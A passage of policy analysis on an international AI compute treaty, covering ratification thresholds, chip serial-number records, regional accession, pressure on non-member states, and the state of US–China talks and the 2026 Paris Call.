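Weighting the entry-into-force rule by compute, as the Montreal Protocol did by consumption, works badly with the present distribution of compute. The United States has 72%, so it could meet a two-thirds threshold alone. To make China's participation necessary, the threshold would have to be above 90%, and then a few medium-sized hosts could block the treaty by staying out together.

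The Non-Proliferation Treaty's mixed rule fits better. An AI agreement could require ratification by the United States and China, plus states that host, say, half of the compute elsewhere. Only the United States and China would each have a veto, which they already have in practice because neither will accept strict limits without the other. The agreement would not have to name Taiwan, whose companies could supply their records as participants.

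Negotiators could also let willing states proceed if a named member refused to join. The 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons from Latin America set demanding conditions for taking effect, but let each state waive them for itself. Eleven states had done so by 1969, and the treaty began to apply among them while others waited. A similar waiver would suit AI safety testing and chip records better than a limit on training.

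### Who should join first

The United States and China would need to declare their chips at about the same time, so that neither could adjust its figures after seeing the other's. Each could first publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its declaration. They could then exchange the declarations on the same day and check that each matched its fingerprint.

Chip suppliers should start keeping records as early as possible, even before the treaty takes effect. If the world's stock of compute grew 2.5-fold a year, chips with recorded serial numbers would make up most of it within a year. Inspectors would still have to find the older, unrecorded chips, and each month of delay in starting the records would add to their number.

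Companies could also start before governments finish negotiating. Lifland wants AI companies to report regularly how they divide their compute among AI research, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors would check these figures and look for hidden compute. He argues that nearly every plan to slow AI needs such checks, including plans that only require safeguards, because a company could switch the safeguards off on chips that nobody was monitoring. He says he has medium confidence in these arguments. An American company's audited reports would not satisfy China, but they would give the company practice in keeping the records that international inspectors would later want.

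Host states compete for data centres, so they would do better to join in regional groups than one by one. If Malaysia admitted inspectors and Thailand did not, a company that disliked inspections could build its next site in Thailand. A common starting date for South-east Asia would reduce that incentive, and Malaysia would not lose data centres by joining before its neighbours.

States with few chips could join later, but they would need a reason to do so. At a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, in November, some of them proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, which governments, businesses and philanthropies would fund together (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). If the regime helped to fund such pools, poorer countries would have a reason to join. Inspectors could also visit one large site instead of many small ones.

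### How to treat states that stay out

A state can accept inspections without joining the regime, as Taiwan does under nuclear safeguards, and members would have little reason to punish it. The problem for members is a state that has many chips and refuses both to join and to be inspected.

The MIRI draft gives the strictest answer. Scher and colleagues would let only Parties own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised, or the factories that make such chips. At the Bridgetown summit, by contrast, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. A government that agrees with her is unlikely to accept a rule written by the two countries with the most chips unless it gets a real share of the benefits.

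Trade restrictions can bring countries into an agreement when they come with help. The Montreal Protocol restricted members' trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside it, and its members set up a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes. Every UN member eventually joined. This is probably the best historical evidence that a coalition can draw in the rest of the world. But industry had found substitutes for most uses of the chemicals, whereas a country that wants its own frontier model may not accept access to someone else's as a substitute.

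Denying chips to states that refuse inspection would also require a change in export policy. American controls currently aim to keep advanced chips from China. Under a joint regime, the United States and China would have to set the same conditions for selling chips to third countries, and China would have to stop its own companies from supplying states that refused inspection. Otherwise, Huawei could fill the orders that Nvidia turned down.

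Even a complete embargo would take effect slowly, because the embargoed country could keep using the chips it already had. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, it would need about 290 days to perform 10^27 FLOP.

Members can judge how urgently they need to deal with a non-member country by comparing its import records with satellite images of its data centres and power stations, and by watching for unusual purchases of memory or network equipment. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, they might safely leave the country alone if it had only a few thousand chips and a small AI industry, unless several such countries could pool their chips.

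Economic sanctions penalize states that stay out of the regime, but they rarely work fast. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after its first nuclear test in 2006, and the country had carried out five more by 2017. A training run takes weeks or months, so members would have to agree on sanctions in advance and apply them when a state expelled inspectors, without waiting for proof of a forbidden run.

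If all this failed, the MIRI draft would allow what it calls Protective Actions, including measures to disrupt the development of superintelligence. It also has a dispute procedure to make unnecessary action less likely. The threat of such actions could deter a government from starting a dangerous project, or lead it to build its data centres underground. Members would need very good evidence before they acted, which would be hardest to get in a country that admitted no inspectors. Broad membership would help, because action that 150 states had approved would look less like two great powers protecting their lead.

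### Where official talks stand

The American–Chinese dialogue on AI came out of the May 2026 summit in Beijing. China announced it as a formal outcome, while Washington at first issued no parallel statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. On 20 September in New York, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials a system of incident alerts. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks. Leaving them out probably made agreement easier, but a verification regime would have to address them, because it would need to account for smuggled chips and offer new ones.

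Some researchers had hoped for more from the presidents' meeting that month. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wanted a joint presidential statement and argued that the two countries could help give people the time they need to learn to control AI. Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies in Beijing, similarly urged both governments to move quickly, citing signs that American and Chinese developers were starting to agree that AI safety is important.

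The presidents approved the dialogue and the incident channel on 25 September or shortly before. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese report, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), described them as a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Both gave November as the date. As of 17 November the talks were still due, and neither side had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

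With an alert channel, each government chooses what to report and the other has no right to check, so the channel is not a form of verification. It can still be a useful start. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the treaty that banned most nuclear tests. But they had already been negotiating about tests for years, while the United States and China have not publicly begun to negotiate limits on AI training.

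France has brought together a group that includes neither the United States nor China. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration of 9 November, commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a shared public repository of results and better incident reporting. It gives the Network of AI safety institutes a role in making test results comparable. Developers promise to support independent evaluation where it is appropriate and proportionate to the risk. The declaration creates no right of inspection and sets no limit on training.

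The number of signatories to the Paris declaration changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies, and says that others could still join. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but drops the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Canadian version does not include verification among the urgent priorities. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) do, but neither explains who would verify what.

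*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that neither the United States nor China signed the call, though Bessent took part in the Paris meeting. Google and Meta did not sign either, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did. Their signatures give the group a link to American developers that it lacks with the American government. These companies can let foreign testers examine their models, but they cannot guarantee that access if the American government orders them to end it.

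Two weeks later, in Bridgetown, Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. They could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). A framework of general principles might be ready by then, but inspections would almost certainly take longer, since negotiators spent more than two years on the nuclear test-ban treaty after decades of earlier work on detecting explosions. The United States and China could use the UN talks to explain a bilateral agreement to the states whose data centres and chip records they would need access to, but they would have to negotiate its main terms themselves.
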